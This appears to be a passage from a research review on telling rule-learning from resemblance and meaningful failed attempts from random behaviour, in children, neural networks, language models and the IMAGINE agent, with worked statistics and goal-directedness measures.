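These results mean that two agents with the same design, the same reward and equally good training scores may have learned different things, so a test on one is weak evidence of what another has learned. The same caution applies to IMAGINE's attention vectors, which Colas and colleagues plotted for one trained agent. The researcher's list of possible rules may also leave out the right one. The best answer found so far is a single colour channel, which a person would not have noticed by looking at the maze, and the reasonable question "Colour or shape?" did not include that possibility.

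### Class and similarity in language models

Language models allow a more direct test of whether agents extend knowledge by category or by resemblance. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The word is invented, so the models could not have learned the answer in training. Extending a new property from a category to its members is called property inheritance.

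Members of a category usually resemble one another, so it is hard to tell whether a model is using membership or similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore chose examples in which a non-member resembles the category more than a member does. By a measure based on human judgements, a bee is more similar to birds in general (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). A model that uses membership should extend a new property of birds to penguins and not to bees, while one that uses similarity should favour bees.

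The models relied on both category membership and similarity. Their answers matched category membership in 79% to 90% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. But they were also more inclined to say yes when the item and the category were more similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured using human judgements. On average, they still leaned towards yes for members that were not very similar to their category, so membership seems to count for more than similarity.

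People do the same, so this is not obviously a defect. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Steven Sloman in which people were more willing to extend a property of birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds.

The models in that study had already been trained on a great deal of text about birds and dogs. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing categories. They arranged eight things with nonsense names in a three-level tree, where things on the same branch shared properties. They then mixed sentences about individual things, such as "bisder chubbles bragely", into the models' ordinary training text, without ever describing the tree.

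The test was whether a property mentioned for one thing would spread to its closest neighbour. For the neighbour E, the measure was

induction advantage = log p(P | E) − average of log p(C_i | E)

Here P is a property that the text given to the model mentions only for the other member of the pair, and each C_i is a property of something in a different category. If a model gives P a probability of 0.02 and each C_i a probability of 0.005, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.4.

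The advantage was positive, so the models had extended properties along the branches of a tree they had never seen. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between neighbours and others disappeared. The models lost the pattern after training on these sentences stopped. Among models trained on the same sentences, larger ones had a smaller advantage. Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models memorised the individual facts faster, and suggest that this gave them less need for categories.

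This is good evidence that ordinary training text can produce categories, much as IMAGINE has to build "living thing" from a caregiver's descriptions, but it doesn't show whether a model is using the category or only resemblance. In the invented tree, the closest neighbours also had the most properties in common, so a model that used only resemblance would show the same advantage. To distinguish the two, the test would need something like a penguin, which belongs to the category but shares few properties with the other members.

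English speakers may form "happiness" from "happy" by applying a rule or by analogy with words such as "sadness". *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that rules and analogy make the same predictions wherever a pattern is regular, so a model's success on a regular pattern is not evidence that it learned a rule. The study examined word formation because it varies more than sentence structure does. It compared the language model GPT-J with rule-based and analogical cognitive models on four classes of adjectives, both real and invented, and concluded in favour of analogy.

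A closer parallel to Playground would be to train a model on text in which an invented verb takes only animals as its object. If the model then accepted the verb with cacti, roses and even plants that have little in common with animals, but not with lamps, similarity would be a poor explanation. Errors on irregular cases can also suggest that a learner is using a rule, since one that says "goed" is unlikely to have copied it.

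### What internal evidence adds

Looking inside a model can help when several explanations predict the same behaviour. In CoinRun, for example, the critic's estimates favoured the wall, but this was not visible in what the agent did. However, some methods give only vague results. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image most affected the critic's estimates. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the maps could not show whether the coin mattered as well.

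Sobotka and colleagues grouped the invented things by how similar the models' internal representations of them were. In one model with a billion parameters, this reproduced the whole tree without a mistake, but only after the model had been trained on the tree. The categories were therefore present inside the model, not just in the researchers' description of its answers. Information can still be present without being used, as with the robots whose networks had located an object that the arm then failed to reach.

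Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the internal activity that causes a model to extend a property. They used distributed alignment search, a method that finds a part of the activity and tests its role by intervening on it. The parts responsible for property inheritance carried information about both category and similarity, and the researchers conclude that the two are fundamentally entangled. If so, rule and resemblance may not be separate in these models.

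The same kind of intervention would be fairly easy in IMAGINE, because its attention vectors are explicit lists of numbers. Researchers could change the entry for "cactus" in the vector for "grow any living thing" and check whether the reward function stops recognising grown cacti. They could then check whether changing the entries for colour has any effect. Repeating this across many random seeds would show how often the agents learn the category rather than something else that happens to work.

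## When does a wrong answer show that a rule was learned?

A child can say "went" from memory but has to build "goed", most likely by analogy with pairs such as "walk" and "walked". Some mistakes are therefore better evidence of what a child has learned than correct answers are.

### "Wugs" and "goed"

In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko tested four- to seven-year-olds on made-up words. She showed them a drawing of a birdlike creature called a "wug", then showed them two of the creatures and let them finish the sentence. They said "wugs" 91% of the time, so they had not simply memorised a list of plurals. But they gave "tasses" as the plural of "tass" only 36% of the time, although they gave "glasses" as the plural of "glass" 91% of the time. Many of them must have learned "glasses" as a separate word, or learned a rule that did not cover words ending in "s", but their correct use of "glasses"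 did not reveal this.

In a 1992 study, Gary Marcus and others analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from transcripts of 83 children's everyday speech. They measured how often the children overregularised, or put a regular ending on an irregular word, as in "goed". The median rate was only 2.5%. Children usually began making these errors after a period of using irregular forms correctly, and continued to make them at a low rate for years. They made fewer errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents used often.

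Marcus and his co-authors proposed that children say "goed" when they fail to recall "went", because remembering "went" blocks the rule that adds "-ed". On this account, the child already knows that "went" is the right word, so the error is a lapse of memory rather than a false belief about English.

Others doubted that a learner needs a rule to make such errors. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense, using only weighted connections between the two. They began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most regular. The network started to overregularise verbs it had got right, and later recovered, much as children do.

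Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the training schedule had caused this pattern. The share of regular verbs had jumped suddenly from 20% to 80%, and children experience no such jump. The 1992 study supported them, since children's overregularisation did not rise with the share of regular verbs they heard or used. But in the early 1990s Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks that overregularised without any sudden change in the training data, so the schedule cannot be the whole explanation.

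Pinker and Prince also pointed to stranger errors, such as the network giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail". A learner with a rule for adding "-ed" should fall back on it for an unfamiliar verb and produce "mailed". "Membled" is therefore stronger evidence that a learner lacks the rule than "goed" is that a learner has it.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people can agree on what a new sentence means without applying a formula to its words. For example, a green cube is a cube that is green, but a green card is a US residence permit. Both sides of the past-tense debate still accept that a child who says "goed" has extended the regular pattern to an irregular verb. They disagree about how the child's mind stores that pattern, which the error alone cannot show.

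### When a cow is a "dog"

Toddlers also stretch the meanings of words, for example by calling a cow "dog". This is called overextension, and it has at least three possible explanations. The child's category may be too broad, so that "dog" covers any four-legged animal. The child may know the word "cow" but fail to retrieve it. Or the child may have no word for cows and deliberately use the nearest one.

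All three children say the same thing, but they should respond differently when an adult names an animal and asks them to point to it:

| Explanation | Asked for the "dog" | Asked for the "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Category too broad | points to the dog or the cow | depends on whether the child knows the word |
| Failure to retrieve the word | points to the dog | points to the cow |
| Deliberate stretch | points to the dog | does not know |

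If the test shows only pictures of a dog and a cow, a child who has never heard "cow" could find the right picture by elimination, so the test should include another animal that the child cannot name. A child whose "dog" category includes cows might still point to the dog every time because it is the best example.

In 1977, the psychologists Thomson and Chapman tested whether five children of about two understood words as broadly as they used them. They first found words that each child used too broadly when naming pictures. They then showed the child pairs of pictures, one that fitted the word and one that the child had wrongly given the same name, and asked which one the word named. The children often chose correctly, but they overextended some words in both tests. Fremgen and Fay argued in 1980 that this method could itself cause comprehension errors, and they found none with a different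 procedure. Overextension in speech is therefore weak evidence that a child's category is too broad.

### Planting exceptions in the training data

Researchers can control how often a neural network sees a word, whereas nobody knows exactly how often a child has heard "went". Hupkes and colleagues did this with an artificial language whose instructions edit strings of letters. The instruction "echo" repeats the last letter of a string and "remove_first" discards the first of two strings, so "echo remove_first A , B C" gives B C C.

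Their test has four steps:

1. Choose four pairs of functions, such as "echo" with "remove_first".
2. Wherever a pair occurs in the training data, replace the normal answer with one that breaks the rules. In the example, the answer becomes A B C.
3. Keep these exceptions rare. In the main experiment, their number was 0.1% of the number of times the rarer function of the pair occurred.
4. Throughout training, record whether the network answers each exception with the rule's answer (B C C), the exception (A B C) or something else.

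The training data never gives the rule's answer for these pairs. If the network produces B C C, it must have derived that answer from how "echo" and "remove_first" behave elsewhere.

| Architecture | Highest share of rule-following answers | What happened later in training |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68% | fewer rule-following answers, but many that fitted neither the rule nor the exception |
| Convolutional network | 79% | an almost direct change from the rule to the exceptions |
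| Transformer (the architecture of today's language models) | 88% | a gradual change from the rule to the exceptions |

The curves depended heavily on how rare the exceptions were. At 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised. At 0.01%, the LSTM and the transformer were still applying the rule to the exceptions at the end of training, and only the convolutional network had learned some of them. A peak of 88% therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

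Hupkes and colleagues take overgeneralisation as evidence that a network has internalised a rule, but another of their experiments shows how narrow such a rule can be. The training strings had at most five letters, and the LSTM's accuracy dropped to zero on strings of six. The other two architectures handled slightly longer strings before they also failed. If the LSTM had learned to "repeat the last letter", one extra letter should have made little difference. Its overgeneralisations show that it had learned a pattern beyond its examples, but the pattern covered only short strings.

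### Idioms and corrupted answers

*A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) still describes overgeneralisation as one of the less tested aspects of compositionality. The most natural test uses idioms, which are exceptions a language already contains. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) tracked how networks translated 20 English idioms into Dutch over the course of training. It counted a translation of "by heart" as an overgeneralisation if it contained "hart", the Dutch word for the organ. The correct phrase is "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head".

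Early in training, the networks produced little more than common Dutch words. They then translated the idioms literally, and finally began to memorise the correct translations. Literal translation peaked at about the same level for small and large training sets, but networks trained on less data were still making more of these errors at the end.

When an idiom was surrounded by ten random words, the networks translated it literally in nearly every case. They had stored the exception but could retrieve it only in a suitable context. Similarly, a child who knows "went" still sometimes says "goed".

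However, a network would also produce a literal translation if it had merely learned which Dutch word usually goes with which English one. The same networks often changed their translation of one half of an ordinary sentence when the researchers altered a noun in the other half. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule for building a translation from its parts.

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, used random exceptions instead. Her models read short stories about people moving between rooms and answered yes-or-no questions about where someone was. She reversed the correct answers to some of the training questions, and then measured

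d = accuracy on the untouched questions − accuracy on the reversed questions

where the original answers count as correct for both. A model that has memorised everything scores 100% and 0%, so d = 1. A model that follows the rule everywhere does equally well on both, so d = 0.

In Duneau's test, a model built from simulated quantum circuits, joined according to the grammar of the story, followed the rule until the share of reversed answers passed 30%. A neural network showed no clear trend and had probably memorised many of the ordinary answers too. Duneau tested only one model of each type, so the difference may have little to do with quantum circuits. Because there were only two possible answers, she also cannot tell whether a model followed the rule or failed to learn the exception for some other reason. Hupkes and colleagues could tell these apart because their networks could give many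 different wrong answers.

### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared the errors people and a neural network made with the same invented language. Four of its words stand for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red and "lug" for blue. The other three are functions. "Dax fep" means three red circles, "dax blicket lug" means red, blue, red, and "dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order. After studying 14 examples, 25 people answered 10 new instructions.

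The network was a transformer trained on 100,000 small learning problems, each with its own made-up language. For the test, it received the 14 examples in its input and had no further training.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that were longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| One-to-one errors, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
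| Order errors, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

In a one-to-one error, each word becomes one circle, as if "fep" were the name of a colour. In an order error, the circles keep the order of the words, so "dax kiki lug" becomes red, blue.

People seem to bring these preferences to the task. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of similar instructions without any examples. Of these, 62% translated one-to-one, 79% kept the order of the words, and all but two gave every instruction a different meaning. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019) had already found the same three biases.

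While training the network, Lake and Baroni deliberately replaced some correct answers with one-to-one translations and misapplied rules, about as often as people make these errors. The similarity between the network's errors and people's is therefore poor evidence that they have the same causes. A program that applied the correct rules with human-like lapses also predicted people's answers on this task about as well as the network did. The errors fit both accounts, as "goed" did in the past-tense debate.

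Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a version of the network that had been trained only on correct answers. They tested it on 100 other instructions from the same language, each with every possible assignment of words to colours. It got 51 instructions right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment.

They also changed how often "fep" repeats a colour. The network could learn to repeat it two to eight times, the range used in its training, though less well for higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat it just once or nine times. When they trained a new network without any functions that repeat a colour four times, it could not reliably learn to do so, although it had practised three and five. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method does not automatically extend to kinds of problem that were missing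 from training. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to infer the missing four easily, but they did not test any people.

### Three criteria and where they mislead

Together, these studies suggest that a wrong answer is meaningful if it follows from a rule that the learner's data supported, if the learner makes the same kind of error on the other items the rule applies to, and if the learner corrects it after seeing counter-evidence.

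"Goed" meets the criterion of support, because a child hears many verbs that end in "-ed". It is less clear whether people's one-to-one errors meet it. Four of the seven words did follow a one-to-one rule, but the examples also showed "fep" tripling a colour. Lake and Baroni counted people's answers only if they had first reproduced the relevant examples correctly, so they had seen the evidence against a one-to-one rule. Their errors were systematic, but seem to come more from a prior preference than from the data.

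A learner can also make consistent errors by following a shortcut that fits most of its training data. Baroni discusses the suspicion that networks choose between singular and plural verbs by copying the number of the first noun in the sentence. This works for "the dogs near the house bark". In "the dogs that the man feeds bark", it would change "feeds" to "feed", and it would cause the same error in every sentence of this form. The network would be following a rule about word order rather than grammar. So a meaningful error shows that the learner has some rule, but it may not be the one the observer has in mind. To find out which rule it is, the observer needs cases where the possible rules predict different answers, just as when choosing between a rule and a resemblance.

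Researchers suspected that one network was copying number from the first noun. Others later examined its internal connections and found that the few units that carried the noun's number were strongly connected to units that responded to sentence structure, which suggests that the network was doing more than copying.

Support also depends on how generous the observer is. Goodale and Mascarenhas looked closely at one instruction, which in plain words reads "red surround blue after blue thrice". The correct answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. They collected the network's answers for 4,320 assignments of words to colours:

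| Answer | Examples in a fixed order | Examples in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46% | 64% |
| Red on both sides of all the blues | 24% | 22% |
| All the blues, then the reds | 30% | 14% |

Putting red on both sides makes sense if "surround" applies to everything that follows it. The language does not allow this, because "surround" takes only single colour words, but a person could easily read the instruction that way. Counting these answers as acceptable raises the network's score from 46% to 70%.

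With the examples in a fixed order, the network answered with all the blues followed by the reds 1,282 times, although no reading of the instruction gives that answer. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) contrasts systematic errors with erratic "glitches", but this glitch recurred, so an error can be repeated without following from any sensible rule.

A recurring error counts as evidence of a rule if it persists through changes that don't affect the rule and disappears when the rule no longer applies. The choice of colours should make no difference in this language. But when Goodale and Mascarenhas changed which colour appeared only on its own in the examples, the network's accuracy on this instruction ranged from 16% for yellow to 62% for green. Hupkes and colleagues similarly replaced a function with a synonym that had appeared only in very short instructions during training. Among pairs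 of instructions with at least one wrong answer, the transformer gave the same answer to both in 34% of cases, the LSTM in 14% and the convolutional network in 9%. In most of these pairs, therefore, the answer depended on which of the two words the instruction contained.

Rare errors can also be evidence of a rule. Children overregularise only about one irregular form in forty, but if Marcus and his co-authors are right, the rule is always available and children usually don't apply it because they remember the irregular form. Invented words like Berko's are a better test of whether a child has learned the rule, because the child has no remembered form that could block it.

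The criterion of yielding to counter-evidence needs the most care, because some good generalisations should survive a counterexample. It is still sensible to believe that birds fly after seeing a penguin. *A Grounded Approach to Modeling Generic Knowledge Acquisition* (Beser, Cecil and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of child learning that treats such statements this way. Each time the model observes a bird flying, the strength *a* of the link between birds and flying rises to *a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), so two observations take it from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.36. Hearing "birds fly" immediately sets it to the maximum of 1. The formula can only raise the strength, so seeing a penguin on the ground leaves it unchanged. On its own, the formula would protect a false generalisation in the same way.

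How much evidence should be enough also depends on the kind of exception. Duneau's reversed answers were random, so ignoring them was correct. In the test by Hupkes and colleagues, the exceptions were the correct answers, but the transformer never learned them at a rate of 0.01%. It did learn them at 0.1%, so an observer who had tried only the lower rate might have concluded that the transformer could not give up the rule.

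A learner can also stop making an error without having learned the exception. The LSTM gave fewer and fewer rule-following answers, but often replaced them with answers that fitted neither the rule nor the exception. A learner that memorises every example will learn any exception easily, whether or not it ever had a rule. The evidence is better when a learner gets the exception right and still applies the rule to new cases, like a child who has settled on "went" but says "ricked" when asked for the past tense of the invented verb "rick".

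## How can an observer tell a meaningful failed attempt from random or incompetent behaviour?

An observer can easily compare a child's "goed" with the rule that could have produced it. When an agent fails to grow a lamp, the observer can judge only from the path of its hand and the objects it touched. Colas and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how IMAGINE's agents explore, because they wanted to credit sensible attempts as well as successful ones.

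### The interesting interaction count

They called an interaction interesting if an observer could infer that the agent was pursuing a goal. Bringing water to a plant qualifies, and so does bringing water to a lamp, although the lamp doesn't grow. They drew up one set of these interactions for the training goals, one for the held-out goals, and an extra set in which the agent brings food or water to furniture or to another supply, which achieves nothing in Playground.

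The interesting interaction count for the extra set is

IC_extra = Σ_i Σ_t δ(i, t)

- i runs over the interactions in the extra set.
- t runs over the last 600 attempts.
- δ(i, t) is 1 if interaction i has occurred at the end of attempt t, and 0 otherwise.

Colas and his co-authors consider attempts to grow furniture meaningful for an agent that does not yet know that furniture can't grow, and compare them to a child trying to feed a doll. Such acts are hard to interpret, because a child who holds a spoon to a doll's mouth may be pretending and know that dolls don't eat.

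Agents that invented goals had higher counts for the extra set and the held-out goals than agents that never did. The two groups had about the same count for the training goals.

The most informative comparison is with an "oracle", a version of the system that invents only achievable goals. Its agents had the highest count for the held-out goals, but their count for the extra set did not rise. Practising more goals is therefore not enough to make agents carry water to lamps, and they apparently also need to practise phrases like "grow any lamp".

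Inventing goals did not raise either count for agents with the flat policy. But these agents were poor at their training goals, so they may have been too clumsy to carry anything to a lamp.

In two further controls, agents either invented random strings of known words or practised with random numbers in place of goal embeddings. Neither change significantly improved success on held-out goals, so invented goals do not help generalisation merely by adding noise to the training. These results do not show whether an agent that waters a lamp is trying to grow it.

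In another variant, the agents invented about twice as many phrases outside the held-out set, half of them random. They did what the held-out goals describe more often overall, but their success rate when given those goals was not significantly better than that of agents that invented no goals. So doing these things more often doesn't show that agents can do them more reliably when given them as goals.

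The count also depends on skill. In Colas and colleagues' study, agents had a higher count when they could invent only half as many goals. The researchers explain that these agents had more time to practise each goal and probably became better at it.

### Why a high count is hard to interpret

The count includes an act regardless of the agent's goal at the time. If an agent trying to grasp a lamp bumps into it while holding water, this adds to the count for the extra set. That is reasonable for a measure of exploration, because the agent can replay the attempt later and learn something about another goal. But the count is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

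The partner's way of arranging scenes makes the problem worse. An agent that invents "grow any lamp" always gets a supply in the scene, whereas for "grasp any lamp" the partner places a lamp and two random objects. If it draws these evenly from the 32 types, at least one is a supply in only

1 − (30/32)² ≈ 12%

of scenes. Agents that invent goals therefore have many more opportunities to bring a supply to a lamp by accident.

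The comparison with the oracle does not rule this out, because the oracle's agents too have fewer opportunities to bring supplies to furniture than agents that practise growing lamps. The oracle's agents often practise growing plants, in scenes with a plant, water and one random object, which is furniture in about 31% of cases.

The count also has two smaller problems. The notation suggests that the extra set has one entry for each goal phrase. If so, an agent that brings water to a red lamp scores four times, under "grow red lamp", "grow any lamp", "grow red furniture" and "grow any furniture". The count also uses only the end of each attempt, so an agent that tries water on a lamp, gets no result and carries the water elsewhere may score nothing.

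### What people infer from movement

The definition of an interesting interaction depends on what a person could infer, and people readily infer goals. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed nine people videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake and asked them to think aloud. Observers said the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. One thought it was following a system ("1 down, one right, then 2 down one right"). Another comment was that it was just trying out different moves.

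Hilpert and his co-authors had asked what was going on in "the brain of the agent", which may have encouraged such answers. In a second study, with 34 people, they used less human-like robots and told participants beforehand what each robot was supposed to do. This suited their aim of studying how people understand learning, but observers who already know the goal cannot provide independent evidence that the behaviour reveals it.

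*Navigates Like Me* (2023) examined how people tell AI players from human ones in a video game. Some judges mentioned whether a player seemed goal-directed. The coders who classified the judges' comments agreed fairly well about this feature (Cohen's κ between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But they were agreeing about what the judges had written, which does not show that the judges were right about the players. The study also suggests that people's beliefs about what AI can do may influence how goal-directed they think an AI player is.

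Human ratings would be more useful if the raters did not know the goal. Researchers could show them clips of an agent with the goal "grow lamp", clips of the same agent in the same scene with other goals, and clips of random movement. The raters would choose the goal from a list that included "none". Their rate of correct choices would measure how well people can infer the goal from the movements, and a rate above chance would show that the movements contain information about the goal.

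### A test in five steps

A fuller test of whether an agent is trying to grow a lamp could go as follows:

1. **Check that the agent has the skill.** Give it trained goals such as "grow red lion", and record separately how often it picks up a supply and how often it gets the supply to the lion. This resembles the separate scores for robots and the requirement of capability in goal misgeneralisation. An agent that drops the water on the way to half the lions will probably also drop it on the way to lamps.
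2. **Change only the goal.** Put the same objects in the same positions, with a supply in every scene, and compare "grow lamp" with another goal. A consistent difference in behaviour must then come from the goal.
3. **Repeat the comparison with other furniture, other colours and separately trained agents.** If the agent has learned that supplies make things grow, it should treat sofas like lamps and blue lamps like red ones, just as a child with a rule for the past tense makes the same kind of error on many verbs. Separately trained agents matter because two agents with equally good training scores can have learned different things.
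4. **Test the learned reward function without the policy.** Check whether it recognises a lamp that has grown and rejects one that has not. The two may have generalised differently.
5. **Give the agent counter-evidence.** Let it practise "grow lamp" and then repeat the first two steps. If it was applying a rule that it can revise, it should bring supplies to lamps less often and still bring them to lions. If it stops bringing them to lions as well, it has probably lost the skill. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because a correct reward function returns 0 whatever the agent does to the lamp and so gives it no hint about what to do instead.

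The agent's choice of supply can also help identify the rule. If the scene contains both food and water, an agent that treats lamps like animals should bring either, while one that has learned what plants need and treats lamps like plants should bring water.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent that reliably grows lions makes 30 attempts with the goal "grow lamp" and 30 with the goal "grasp lamp":

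| Goal | A supply reaches the lamp | No supply reaches the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| grow lamp | 18 | 12 |
| grasp lamp | 3 | 27 |

The rates are 60% and 10%, a difference of 50 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the goal had no influence. A supply reached the lamp in 21 of the 60 attempts. If the goal made no difference, every way of distributing those 21 among the 60 would be equally likely, and the probability that k of them fall under "grow lamp" would be

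P(k) = C(30, k) × C(30, 21 − k) / C(60, 21)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up P(18), P(19), P(20) and P(21) gives about 0.00005. Including equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to about 0.00009, so luck is a very poor explanation.

Even so, the agent may not have been trying to grow the lamp. If the partner arranged the scenes in its usual way, a supply was present in every "grow lamp" scene but in only about 12% of the "grasp lamp" scenes. An agent that ignored its goal and brought a supply to the lamp 60% of the time when one was present would do so, on average, in 18 of the 30 "grow lamp" attempts and about 2 of the 30 "grasp lamp" attempts. The exact test would give an equally strong result for this agent, so the two goals must be tested in matching scenes.

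"Grasp lamp" is also an awkward control. The hand can hold only one object, so picking up the water would keep the agent from grasping the lamp. The figure of 3 out of 30 may be low because this goal discourages carrying water, not because "grow lamp" encourages it.

The agent might also understand "grow" and ignore "lamp". Each scene contains the lamp, a supply and one other object. An agent that always took the supply to one of the other two objects at random would reach the lamp half the time, and would have about an 18% chance of reaching it in 18 or more of 30 attempts. The result is therefore quite compatible with an agent that ignores the noun.

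A better control is to compare "grow lamp" with "grow lion" in the same scene, which contains a lamp, a lion and some water. Both goals use the same verb and require carrying. If the agent takes the water to the lamp under the first goal and to the lion under the second, it must be using the noun.

Finally, all 60 attempts come from one agent, so the small probability is not evidence about other agents with the same design. Suppose ten separately trained agents each brought supplies to the lamp more often under "grow lamp" than under the control goal. If the goal had no influence, the probability of all ten differing in the same direction would be at most 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. To measure success rates, Colas and colleagues use 30 attempts per goal and usually ten separately trained agents, so a test of this size would be practical.

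### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to replace the observer's impression with a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the same two explanations of a path as Langosco and colleagues: an agent pursuing a goal, or a device that only reacts to its surroundings. If both explanations start out equally probable, then

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

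M_g is the average probability of the path over the possible goals, and M_d is its average probability over the possible devices. Orseau and his co-authors tried this in a grid world where the possible goals were four coloured balloons. In their results below, a lower number means a better explanation:

| Path | Device (−ln M_d) | Agent (−ln M_g) | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
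| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Random, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (probability 0.92) |

Encouragingly, the method recognises the long, clumsy route to the balloon as a pursuit. It classifies the random path as a device with a probability of 0.92, but neither explanation fits that path well. Guessing evenly among the four directions would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than both. To identify random behaviour, an observer should therefore compare both explanations with even guessing as well as with each other.

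MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than guessing does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π [ Σ ( log m(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

- π is the policy, and E_π is the average over its behaviour.
- U is the goal, written as a value for each outcome.
- d is a decision, o is what the agent observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions.
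- m is a model of an agent that achieves U to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum is over all degrees of success.

For example, a mouse goes towards some cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best model predicts these rates and scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

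MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any outcome that the agent cannot affect. No agent can make a lamp grow, so every agent scores zero for the goal "the lamp grows", just as it does on the success rate. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a related point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* about a mouse in a maze without cheese. By such a measure, no behaviour in that maze is better than any other, so searching looks the same as wandering at random.

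A useful MEG calculation needs an outcome that the agent can affect, such as a supply reaching the lamp, and should take the instruction into account, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend for agents that receive one. Suppose a scene contains water, a lamp and a lion, and the agent always carries the water to the lamp or the lion, whichever its goal names. If each goal comes up half the time, the lamp gets the water half the time, so MEG is 0 for the outcome "water reaches the lamp", but 0.69 for "water reaches the named object". The second calculation expresses the comparison between "grow lamp" and "grow lion" as a single number.

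Two properties of MEG could mislead an observer. An agent that always avoids the lamp scores as high as one that always goes to it, so the observer has to check separately which the agent is doing. Scores also fall when a goal is easy to achieve. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a grid world, policies scored lower even though they were still optimal. The same applies in Playground, where a scene has only three objects. A supply can easily end up at the lamp by accident, so a single delivery is weak evidence of a goal.

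Testing a skill directly separates a lack of skill from a lack of interest more clearly than either measure does. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and others that begins with such a test, estimating an agent's abilities in controlled tasks. It then compares the agent's behaviour with the best those abilities allow, so clumsiness alone doesn't count against the agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the agent and its goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. "Make the lamp grow", "bring the lamp some water" and "do what worked with lions" all predict the same path to the lamp. This is a good reason to interpret a high score cautiously. But an experiment can answer the narrower question of whether the agent behaves differently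 when only the goal phrase changes, without settling which description is best.

Evidence from inside the agent can also help, especially when a failure looks like incompetence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid towards a goal. They found that the model represented a coarse map of its own approximate position and the goal's, and that its actions were broadly consistent with this map. A move in the wrong direction may therefore be a sensible move towards the goal's position on the model's map. The researchers conclude that behavioural tests alone are not enough.

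A simple internal check for IMAGINE would be to look at the attention vector for "grow any lamp". If it suppresses the entry for lamps, as the vector for "grow any dog" did for dogs, the agent has probably connected the noun to the right object.

### Comparing several reward functions

Colas and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent could train several reward functions and compare their outputs on the same recorded attempts. They expect the outputs to match for invented goals whose meaning follows from known goals, and to differ for meaningless ones. The agent could then avoid practising meaningless goals. An observer could also use the agreement as evidence that a phrase like "grow lamp" has a stable meaning for the agent.

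But lamps never grow in the recorded attempts. A reward function that has learned what "grow lamp" means will always return 0, and so will one that returns 0 for any phrase it cannot interpret. Even two functions that returned 1 at random in 2% of scenes would agree in 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 96% of them. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two random functions, p_o and p_e are both about 96%, so κ is about 0. If every function always returns 0, both are 100% and κ is undefined, so the recorded attempts are not enough to tell a meaningful failure from random or incompetent behaviour.

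Edited scenes would solve this problem. The reward function takes a list of numbers as input, so researchers can increase the lamp's size in that list even though no lamp ever grows in Playground. A function that has extended "grow" to lamps should return 1 when the lamp gets larger and 0 when only a sofa does.

The researchers should also test a scene in which water touches a lamp but the lamp's size doesn't change. If the reward function returns 1, it is detecting contact rather than growth. The agent would then earn a reward for bringing water to the lamp, so what looks like a failed attempt to grow the lamp would be a success under the reward function that trained it.

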